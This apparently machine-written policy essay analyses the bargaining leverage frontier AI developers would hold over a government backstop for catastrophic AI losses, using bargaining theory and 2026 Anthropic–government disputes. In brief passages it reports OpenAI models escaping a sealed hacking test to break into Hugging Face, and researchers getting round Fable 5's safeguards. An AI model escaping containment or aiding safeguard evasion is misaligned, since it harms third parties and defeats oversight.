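# Bargaining leverage of a few systemically important AI developers over the terms of a government backstop

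## Public backstops for extreme AI losses and the terms at stake

A public backstop for AI is a government commitment to pay losses that AI companies and their insurers cannot cover. The United States has made similar commitments for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and since 2024 several researchers have proposed one for the most capable AI systems. Governments want these systems for economic growth and national security, and only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, build them. A frontier developer negotiating a backstop may therefore have more leverage than an ordinary buyer of insurance.

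Developers' bargaining power depends on what each side would lose without an agreement. Developers have the most leverage when they act together and the government has no substitute for them. They have less when they badly need the backstop or when the government can do without any one of them. With enough leverage, they could win a backstop that is cheap, charges every developer the same price regardless of risk, or requires little of them on safety.

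### Who pays first, and who pays last

Insurance replaces the risk of a large loss with a small, certain payment, the premium. An insurer with thousands of unrelated customers can predict its yearly payout fairly well, since only a few of them will suffer a loss in the same year. Catastrophes make payouts harder to predict because they cause many claims at once. Insurers protect themselves by limiting the payout on each policy and buying their own cover from reinsurers. Nobody sells cover for losses above a certain size, which Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts at about $20 billion for a single company with several very large policies combined.

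A backstop adds public money at the top of such a stack. Each payer starts where the one before it stops:

1. The developer pays the first part of any loss from its own funds.
2. Private insurers pay the next part, up to the limit of their policies.
3. An industry pool pays after that. Every frontier developer contributes to it, either in advance or through charges after an accident at any one of them.
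4. The state pays what remains, up to a cap if the law sets one. It may later collect some of the money back from the industry, which is called recoupment.

Most of the AI proposals take this structure from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of coverage under the act: private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by nuclear operators covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. If an AI scheme copied those amounts, insurers would pay $0.5 billion of a $30 billion accident, the pool would pay $13 billion, and the state would pay $16.5 billion. If the pool were $1 billion smaller, the state would have to pay that amount, so the boundaries between the layers matter as much as the premium.

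### The terms on the table

Five terms of the backstop are open to negotiation. Each can be bad for the public by being flat (the same for every developer, whatever its risk), lenient (too generous), or both.

| Term | Flat version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cover | One fee, or one formula based on size, for all developers | A fee below the expected cost of the losses |
| Loss the company bears first | The same amount for a cautious company and a reckless one | An amount too small for the company to notice |
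| Cap on what the developer can owe | One figure for everybody | A low figure, with the excess falling on the state or on victims |
| Repayment after a loss | An equal charge on all developers, including those with no part in it | Partial or slow repayment, or repayment that officials can waive |
| Safety conditions | One checklist, whatever the system can do | Weak rules, or rules that no outsider checks |

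Flat and lenient terms often occur together, but they are different faults. Suppose one developer's expected cost to the scheme is $100 million a year and another's is $300 million. Charging each developer $200 million covers the full expected cost, so the fee is flat but not lenient. The safer company subsidises the riskier one, and neither can lower its fee by becoming more careful. Fees of $50 million and $150 million would follow risk, but they would be lenient because taxpayers would bear half the expected cost.

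The nuclear scheme is a real case of flat pricing for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay damages that another party would otherwise owe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. Once a plant was built, its operator could not lower the fee by taking more care.

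The word "cap" is also ambiguous. It can mean a limit on what the state pays, which protects taxpayers, or a limit on what the developer owes, which protects the developer.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

Public debate runs together three kinds of help that a government might give to AI companies.

Third-party cover compensates people and businesses that an AI system has harmed. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Gregory Allen described the episode in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies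 (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The harm was slight, but a backstop would deal with the same kind of claim at thousands of times the size.

A guarantee for data centre financing protects lenders by paying them when a developer cannot repay what it borrowed to build. Disappointing revenue alone can trigger it, without any accident or victims. The sums are very large, with Trout and colleagues citing projected AI infrastructure spending of about $400 billion a year.

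Rescuing an insolvent company keeps it in business, regardless of what caused its insolvency. The rescue may benefit creditors and shareholders more than it benefits victims.

The bargaining question concerns cover for harm to third parties. Loan guarantees and rescues affect it by shaping what developers and lenders expect. A developer that counts on a rescue has less reason to pay for formal cover or accept conditions in return, and lenders who also expect a rescue will charge it less interest. Government help may not look like a rescue. Trout lists emergency services, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts as ways a government could end up bearing costs that belong to the company at fault.

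### The retreat of private insurers

A state backstop would be largely unnecessary if private insurers could carry the risk, but many are trying to exclude it. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Some of the exclusions are extremely broad. W. R. Berkley filed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they obtain, however. AIG has obtained one and says it has no current plans to use it.

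Insurers have retreated from AI risk unevenly. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers openly cover some perils, such as a model losing accuracy over time. Others get "silent" cover under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, and others are expressly excluded. The researchers relied on insurers' public statements, which are often marketing copy, so their results probably overstate how much an insurer would pay.

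The category of risk that matters for backstops is the one Leung and colleagues place outside conventional private insurance altogether. The only new problem they see in it is the failure of a single underlying model that thousands of companies use. Trout and colleagues cite a count in which three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. A defect at one of them would cause losses for many seemingly unrelated customers at once, almost as if they were a single enormous customer.

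AI developers have little insurance against large losses. OpenAI has obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Specialist AI policies for other companies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own balance sheet to settle a single copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Supporters of a backstop worry about much larger risks than copyright. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

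A shortage of insurance hurts some developers more than others. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, but most of the startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. That assessment uses finances from mid-2025 and is already dated, but the division matters because the largest companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. They can therefore refuse a backstop that a smaller rival might need.

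### Are the fears exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two leading scholars of insurance law, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about the insurability of AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover a good deal of AI liability without mentioning it, and that policies covering it expressly will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to treat AI liability in separate categories, so that problems in one, such as bodily injury, need not spread to the rest.

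CSIS concedes part of this, since several insurers began to offer explicit AI coverage in 2025 and 2026 without help from the federal government. Allen replies that three of the paper's four recommendations (a database of AI incidents, a working group on exclusions, and licensed bodies to verify AI systems) would simply bring about, years sooner, the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect. The fourth is the backstop, which Allen argues would never trigger and would cost nothing if the optimists are right.

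Abraham and Sharkey have the better case on everyday claims. The cyber insurance precedent is much less convincing for catastrophes, because a single accident at the $20 billion ceiling would be larger than the entire American cyber insurance business they describe. Cyber insurance is also an awkward model for anyone who wants cover to come with conditions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently.

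Allen's claim that an unused backstop costs nothing goes too far, because a standing promise can make a developer less careful and its lenders less demanding even if the government never pays out. This tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss is called moral hazard, and it is the reason a backstop's price and conditions matter even if nobody expects to use it.

### What the proposals would charge and require

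Trout's 2024 scheme is the most explicit about price. Every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on expert estimates of the risk. The government would cover developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that the fee falls on the company creating the risk. The money would go to safety research and similar public purposes, and the programme would either have an expiry date or return more of the risk to companies over time. Part of Trout's justification is that governments cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so they may as well charge for that help beforehand.

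That scheme handles only risks that no private insurer could take. For smaller catastrophes, a companion paper, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would hold developers liable even without proof of negligence, make them the only party victims can sue, and require them to carry insurance. In exchange, their liability would be capped. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Developers might ask for a much lower cap.

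In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance, with eligibility rules that adapt as the technology changes. Unlike the nuclear industry's pool under the Price-Anderson Act, this pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, leaving extreme losses to federal reinsurance. This appears to shift more of the worst risk to the public than Price-Anderson does.

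*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, has the broadest coalition behind it, with 37 authors led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance. In it, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the developers, plus bonds that pass some of the risk to investors and a government layer on top. In return for the public layer, they write, the state could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions. They warn against copying the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy and link to evidence of moral hazard.

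CSIS also adopts the layered nuclear model, and reports that the AIUC coalition would put about $500 million in the private layer and an amount in the low tens of billions in the industry pool. Those figures deserve caution, because in the coalition's own text $500 million and $13 billion are the sizes of the nuclear layers, and the coalition labels the proportions of its AI diagram as illustrative. CSIS adds that Congress should prepare the backstop now but authorise it only once loss data exist, and that the statute should define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event and which official certifies one. CSIS is less settled on the nuclear model than its recommendation implies, since the same paper elsewhere calls for a backstop in the style of the terrorism programme. The two models differ mainly in how lenient their terms would be.

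AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a design that relies less on the state. It would use catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return until a disaster occurs and then use their capital to cover the losses. A deep enough market in these bonds would give a government an alternative to its own guarantee. No market that deep exists yet, and Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover even in the cyber market.

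Several of these authors have a stake in the outcome. AIUC would sell policies in the private layer beneath a backstop, as would the insurers QBE and Generali. The coalition's report has 37 authors, including employees of QBE, Generali and the insurance broker Aon, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that a backstop would cover. The report states that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer, and that most authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification bodies, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends them, and a member of Fathom is also among the 37. Trout wrote the 2024 papers as an independent researcher with a grant from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and discloses joining AIUC later. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but insurers and developers would both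 gain from a public layer above their own, so their agreement that one is needed is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested parties would be.

No such scheme was in force in the United States or Europe when the CSIS paper appeared in September 2026. Allen was still asking Congress to prepare one, and found no working European model to copy after the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. China had gone furthest, with guidelines issued by four government bodies in March 2026 that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions. The guidelines aim to speed up AI adoption by widening ordinary cover, but they do not legally promise payment for a frontier developer's catastrophe. Nearly all the terms in the table above are therefore still open, and the affected developers have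 not yet had to accept or refuse any.

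## How each side's fallback sets the price of a backstop

No frontier developer has yet negotiated a backstop, so there are no such negotiations to study. Economists have a theory of how two parties who need each other settle on a price. In that theory, the price depends mainly on each side's fallback, meaning what that side would have if the talks failed.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

Suppose the owner of a house would rather keep it than sell for less than $100,000, and the only interested buyer would pay up to $160,000. Any price in between benefits both. Economists long attributed the exact price to "bargaining ability", which explained very little.

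*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives a definite answer. It lists conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other deal should make both sides better off, and two sides in identical positions should gain equally. The outcome should stay the same if deals the two sides would not have chosen are ruled out, or if either side's satisfaction is measured on a different scale. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks meets all these conditions. When the two sides can pay each other money, this means that each gains the same amount. The house sells for $130,000, which leaves the owner and the buyer each $30,000 better off than with no sale.

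When one side's fallback improves, the price moves in that side's favor by half the improvement. If the owner's position without a sale improves by $20,000, the price rises by $10,000.

Nash's theory leaves out the haggling itself. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models it as two parties taking turns making offers. In one version, impatience pushes them to settle, and in the other, the risk that the talks will collapse does. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's split. So two self-interested parties would end up close to the equal split even if neither cared about fairness.

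### Threats that count

A fallback can help in two ways. The owner of the house might be collecting rent during the talks, which makes delay easier to bear. Or the owner might have a rival offer of $120,000, which helps only if the owner would actually break off the talks and take it. That would be foolish with $130,000 available from the first buyer. A rival offer of $140,000 would matter, because the first buyer would have to match it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, predicted that a rival offer would not affect the price unless the bargainer really would take it. Their prediction performed well in the laboratory compared with the conventional method, which treats the rival offer like rent.

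Threats work in much the same way. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, follows Thomas Schelling in doubting that negotiators can often bind themselves to a final offer. The other side can dismiss an ultimatum as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would benefit the side that made it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to threats, with each side first declaring what it will do if the talks fail. But the survey points out that this version works only if both sides are bound by their declarations.

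The threat that matters for a backstop is that a developer might refuse to offer its best systems in a country, or to the government itself, unless it gets cover. Withdrawing would also mean losing the revenue it earns there. If the developer would make more money by carrying on without cover, the government can ignore the threat.

### Bargaining together or apart

A government would deal with several developers, so the outcome also depends on whether they bargain as a group. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models an employer that must reach agreement with two groups of workers. Before bargaining starts, the groups choose whether to organise jointly or separately. They organise jointly if they are substitutes, meaning roughly that either can do much of the other's work, and separately if they are complements, meaning that the work of each is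 worth little without the other.

Goeddeke (2010), in *The influence of heterogenous bargaining strengths on optimal wage negotiations*, summarises why substitutable groups of workers gain from forming a joint union while complementary groups gain from bargaining separately. A joint union stops an employer from playing substitutable groups off against each other. A complementary group can do a lot of damage by striking alone, and when it bargains for itself it ignores the harm to the other group. *Multi-union Bargaining* finds the same pattern of mergers when unions and the firm negotiate over employment as well as wages.

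Hospitals in the United States are a more recent example. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining*, explain that an insurer can lose more from dropping several hospitals together than the sum of what it would lose from dropping each one alone. Patients can use the hospital across town if one leaves the network, but not if both do, so a merger between the two may raise prices.

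Developers seeking a backstop are in the same position as the hospitals or the workers, except that they are also buying something from the government. Their leverage would lower the premium they pay.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. Three developers want cover. Each gains *B* = 20 from having it, before paying any premium, and the state would take on expected losses of *L* = 10 for each. The state's benefit from having all three at work is 100. With two it would still get 90, because they could do most of what the missing one did. With none it would get 0. Assume for now that a developer without cover would withdraw.

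Call the premium *p*, and call the state's loss of benefit if a particular deal fails *m*. The developer gains *B* − *p* from the deal. The state keeps the benefit *m*, collects *p* and takes on *L*, so its gain is *m* + *p* − *L*. Nash's split makes the two gains equal, which gives:

*p* = (*B* + *L* − *m*) / 2

The premium goes up with the developer's need for cover and with its risk, and goes down with the state's need for the developer.

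If the state bargains with each developer separately, it can count on deals with the other two. It loses 100 − 90 = 10 if one deal fails, so each developer pays (20 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 10. This is the fair price, at which the state breaks even over time, because it equals the developer's expected losses. Separate bargaining produces a fair price here only because *B* happens to equal *L* + *m*.

If the three developers refuse to sign unless all of them are covered, the state loses the whole 100 if the talks fail. The developers' combined gain from cover is 60 and their combined expected losses are 30, so the total premium is (60 + 30 − 100) / 2 = −5. The state therefore covers all three for free and pays them 5 on top. Compared with separate deals, this moves 35 from the state to the developers, although they are no safer or more useful than before.

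That 35 is half the difference between what the state loses if all three developers leave together (100) and the sum of what it loses if each leaves alone (3 × 10 = 30). In the model, the gain from joint bargaining is always half this difference, however much the developers need the cover.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the total premium for all three developers under different assumptions. Their combined expected losses are 30 in every row, so the fair total premium is 30.

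| Assumption changed | Total premium, separate deals | Total premium, joint deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −5 |
| Developers would carry on without cover | 45 | 45 |
| The state has a fallback worth 70 without all three | 30 | 30 |
| Developers would lose 130 in total without a deal, instead of 60 | 65 | 30 |
| Two developers are worth only 40 to the state | −45 | −5 |

Nearly all of the developers' leverage in this example comes from the assumption that they would leave without a backstop. If they would stay in business regardless, the state loses nothing if talks fail. It can charge 45, one and a half times the expected losses, and joint bargaining makes no difference. A partly credible threat to leave has an intermediate effect. If the state saw an even chance that all three would withdraw, it would expect to lose 50 if talks failed, and the total price under joint bargaining would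 be 20.

Suppose the state could get a benefit of 70 without any of the three developers, perhaps from a public laboratory or a foreign supplier. Losing all three would then reduce its benefit by only 30, and their joint premium would return to the fair total of 30.

That result treats the fallback like the rent in the house example. If the state would have to end the talks to use it, the fallback is more like a rival offer and has less effect on the price. Under the original joint deal, the state gains 65, which is a benefit of 100 minus 30 in expected losses and 5 in subsidy. A fallback worth 70 is slightly better, so the developers have to match it, which they can do by giving up the subsidy. The total then rises to 0 instead of 30. A fallback worth 60 would not change the price. A public alternative that is already running should therefore be worth more to a negotiator than one the state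 could use only after talks break down.

Developers need the cover badly if investors or customers would desert them without it. In that case, having no deal might cost the three of them 130 in total, and the joint premium returns to 30. They would still want to bargain together, because separate deals would cost them 65. Needing the cover more raises the price either way, but it does not reduce what they save by bargaining together.

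Developers can also differ in how much they need a backstop. The largest companies could insure themselves through captive insurers, so one of them might gain only 10 from public cover. If it bargained separately, it would pay 5, half of its expected losses. A startup with the same risk that gained 30 from the cover would pay 15.

Suppose three developers have expected losses of 4, 10 and 16, and the state bargains with each separately, reaching premiums of 7, 10 and 13. The riskiest developer's expected losses are 12 higher than the safest's, but its premium is only 6 higher. It pays 3 less than its expected losses, while the safest pays 3 more. So even bargaining with each developer separately does not give the state fully risk-based premiums.

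This result depends on all three valuing cover equally, at 20. They could well do so for extreme losses, because a company that would go bankrupt long before paying such a claim has little reason to care how much larger the claim gets. If riskier developers valued the cover more, by the full amount of their extra expected losses, the premiums would be 4, 10 and 16, and would fully reflect the difference in risk.

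### When no developer can be spared

The last row of the table reverses the result for joint bargaining. Here two developers without the third are worth only 40 to the state, perhaps because each runs a system that the others' systems depend on. If one deal fails, the state now loses 60, so each developer gets free cover plus a payment of 15, and the payments total 45. Losing all three still means losing 100, so a joint deal still costs the state only 5, and the state would much prefer the developers to bargain as a group.

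This is because separate deals let the developers charge for the same benefit more than once. Each of the three can threaten a loss of 60, for a total of 180, but the state has only 100 to lose. In a joint deal, they can threaten only the loss of that 100.

The formula for separate deals can break down when every supplier is essential. Collard-Wexler and colleagues give the example of a carmaker with three essential parts suppliers and a car worth 1. Each supplier's price comes to 0.5, so the carmaker would have to pay 1.5 for the parts and would not sign. The same happens with the backstop if losing any one developer wipes out the state's entire benefit. The three developers would demand a total subsidy of 105, leaving the state 35 worse off than with no deal. Either the talks fail or the parties have to divide the gains some other way.

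With the original figures, developers gain by bargaining together when two of them are worth more than about 67 to the state, because they are then substitutes. If two are worth less than that, each is close enough to indispensable that joint bargaining hurts them. In this example, the state therefore has most to fear from a united industry when it can easily do without any one developer but cannot do without all of them, rather than when it depends heavily on every company, as one might assume. The example does not show how closely real developers fit that description.

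The developers' incentives support the same conclusion. A joint subsidy of 5 gives each of them less than 2. An indispensable developer could get 15 by leaving the group and bargaining alone, so it would be tempted to leave. A substitutable developer would stay, because if it left it would pay 10 instead of receiving a small payment.

A group can also break up because it cannot give every member as much as that member could get by leaving. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's theory to cases where members can break away. In one of its examples, three countries would do best in total by all cutting pollution together. But any country that left could still benefit from the other two countries' cuts, and the amounts that each of the three could get by leaving add up to about 1 percent more than full cooperation produces.

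### Limits of the model

The figure for separate deals may be too favourable to the state. The method comes from *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) and assumes that when one deal collapses, the others go ahead at the prices already agreed. In *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019) object that this assumption makes a firm act as if it were bargaining against itself, and makes separate bargaining look too competitive and mergers too harmful.

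The objection makes a large difference here. Suppose that when one developer walks out, the remaining two can reopen their own deals, and that a single developer alone would be worth 70 to the state. One walkout then does the state more damage, because the two who remain are harder to replace and can demand more. The total price of separate deals drops from 30 to 10. Joint bargaining saves the developers 15 instead of 35, because they already have much of the leverage when they bargain separately.

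Nash also assumed that the two sides were equally skilled. In Goeddeke's model, unions differ in strength, and a strong union may gain by joining a weak one even if their members are complements, contrary to the usual advice. Goeddeke also assumes that a merged union is as strong as its members combined. If that held for three developers bargaining together, each as strong as the state, they would take three quarters of the total gain of 130 instead of half, and the subsidy would rise from 5 to 37.5. A difference in patience could have the same effect, since the side that can wait longer gets more. A government three times as impatient as the developers would also pay 37.5.

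Under the same assumption about strength, Goeddeke finds that it makes no difference whether two unions merge or take part as separate parties in a single negotiation with the employer. A government that dealt with all the developers in a single negotiation might therefore face the joint price even if they had never formed an alliance.

People also respond less to fallbacks than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had volunteers bargain with fallbacks that both sides could see and that changed from game to game. Outcomes shifted only about half as much as predicted. If governments and developers behaved similarly, giving the state a fallback of 70 would raise the joint premium from −5 to 12.5 instead of 30. Experienced negotiators with billions at stake may pay closer attention to their fallbacks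 than laboratory volunteers do.

A real government would not know the figures in the formula. Developers know more about their own risks and finances, and they have good reason to understate both their expected losses and their need for cover. If the government estimated the riskiest developer's expected losses at 10 when they were 16, it would charge that developer 10 instead of 13. Uncertainty can also prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides, because each may hold out for better terms, believing the other can concede more.

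The example has only one round of bargaining, but a real backstop would probably come up for renewal. If public services had come to rely on the covered systems by then, the state's fallback would be worse than in the first round.

The state in the model is a single negotiator that will accept any deal better than none. A legislature might refuse to pay companies for accepting free cover, even if the alternative were worse. Voters who relied on the developers' products might push it to settle anyway. Courts could also intervene. Collard-Wexler and colleagues note that an agreement between firms on the same side of a market can count as collusion under antitrust law, so developers planning a joint refusal to sign would have to consider that risk.

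## How much governments and frontier developers depend on each other

Nobody has measured what governments and frontier developers would each lose without a deal on a backstop, but two disputes in 2026 give some idea. In both, the United States government tried to force Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, to change its conduct.

### AI's weight in the economy

Senator Schiff (2026), in *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, puts the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion and warns of a financial crisis if the companies cannot repay their investors. Goddard (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, reports the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of $10.3 trillion of American investment in data centres and related infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), more than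 three times the $400 billion a year that Trout and colleagues cited.

These figures overstate what the country would lose if frontier developers withdrew. Much of the money buys imported chips, which add little to American output. The 3.6 percent is an average over eight years, most of them in the future, so it depends on the boom continuing. It also covers everyone building data centres, including cloud companies that would keep building if one developer left.

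Even so, if investment came in a third below the forecast, spending would fall by 1.2 percent of GDP, including some spending on imports. That might be enough to push a weak economy into recession.

Besides its interest in the building boom, the state has an interest in people using AI. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. They warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After September 11, 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. A government that fears a repeat has its own reasons to want a backstop, which gives developers leverage without their having to threaten anything.

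### Losing one developer or losing all of them

Three providers account for over 80 percent of AI deployments, so losing all of them at once would be extremely disruptive. The figure is much less useful for judging the effect of losing one, because its customers could move to the other two if those had enough computing power.

How easily customers could switch AI suppliers depends on what they use AI for. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a survey that British financial regulators published in November 2024, in which about three quarters of financial firms were already using AI, but general-purpose models of the kind that frontier developers sell made up only about a sixth of the uses. It also notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure could endanger the whole financial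 system. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability, which brings it under the regulators' rules.

Shelby proposes that each firm sort its AI systems by how critical the service is and how easily the firm could replace the model behind it. A bank might use the same model to draft emails and to screen payments for fraud. It could replace the model for emails over a weekend, but it would have to test a replacement for fraud screening thoroughly, because a worse model would still return answers on time and in the right format, and nobody would notice at first that more of them were wrong.

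Some of the best evidence on substitutes comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards on an Anthropic model, Fable 5, and had it find flaws in software. Anthropic then tried the same task on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The same post also describes Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both claims served Anthropic's commercial interests, but they can both be true, because many developers can supply models for routine work even when only one may be able to supply them for the most advanced work.

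Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. No developer can switch off a copy that a government already holds. Open-weight models therefore limit what the state would lose if every American developer withdrew. They limit the loss less in defence, where officials would hesitate to build a Chinese model such as Kimi into sensitive systems even if they ran it themselves. Competition with China also makes losing the whole American industry more damaging, since a pause at home would not stop work abroad.

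Large technology companies are the more obvious replacement for a startup. Google builds its own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have the data centres and the customers. They could probably take over much of one departing developer's business, but they couldn't help the government if the whole industry refused to cooperate, because they would be among those refusing.

### The Pentagon's dispute over conditions of use

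American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped all but its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's resistance on February 24, 2026, by giving Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. Or it might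 use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger in the first threat and as indispensable in the second.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it". The Pentagon was less dismissive. Its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials also kept negotiating after the blacklisting and told Anthropic, "we are very close here".

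Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave way on the two restrictions. Anthropic kept them and lost its Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon never got the terms it wanted from Anthropic.

The courts have since disagreed. On August 27 Judge Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin struck down the supply chain designation under one law, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that defence contractors not deal with the company. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On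 October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in how the military gets "vital AI technology" during a conflict. Their reasoning implies that the military needs AI but can do without any particular supplier.

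The Pentagon's supporters say it had more at stake than a contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The appeals court majority shared this concern, adding that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. Judge Lin was less concerned, because Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is installed in a national security system and cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model or technically enforce its restrictions.

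The 180 days may be the most useful number in the case for a negotiator. The government set this deadline for itself, so it shows roughly how long officials thought they would need to replace one developer in sensitive work. The estimate depends on other cleared suppliers having been ready. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, and a newcomer might wait as long.

### The export controls of June 2026

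In June the government went further and took two of Anthropic's products off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to hold back the release (*Scoop*, 2026). After officials learned of the Amazon research, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

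The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding too narrow to justify recalling a commercial product, but said it would comply. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

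Lutnick withdrew the controls eighteen days after the letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that neither model needed an export licence any longer. The two sides settled by negotiation rather than in court, and Anthropic made most of the visible concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government research.

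Some of those concessions were smaller than they seem, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. The government was under pressure too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss".

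Anthropic was also in more of a hurry than the government, which weakened its position. It had recently filed to go public and was racing OpenAI to do so (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Investors would not want to buy into a company whose main product the government might switch off at any time.

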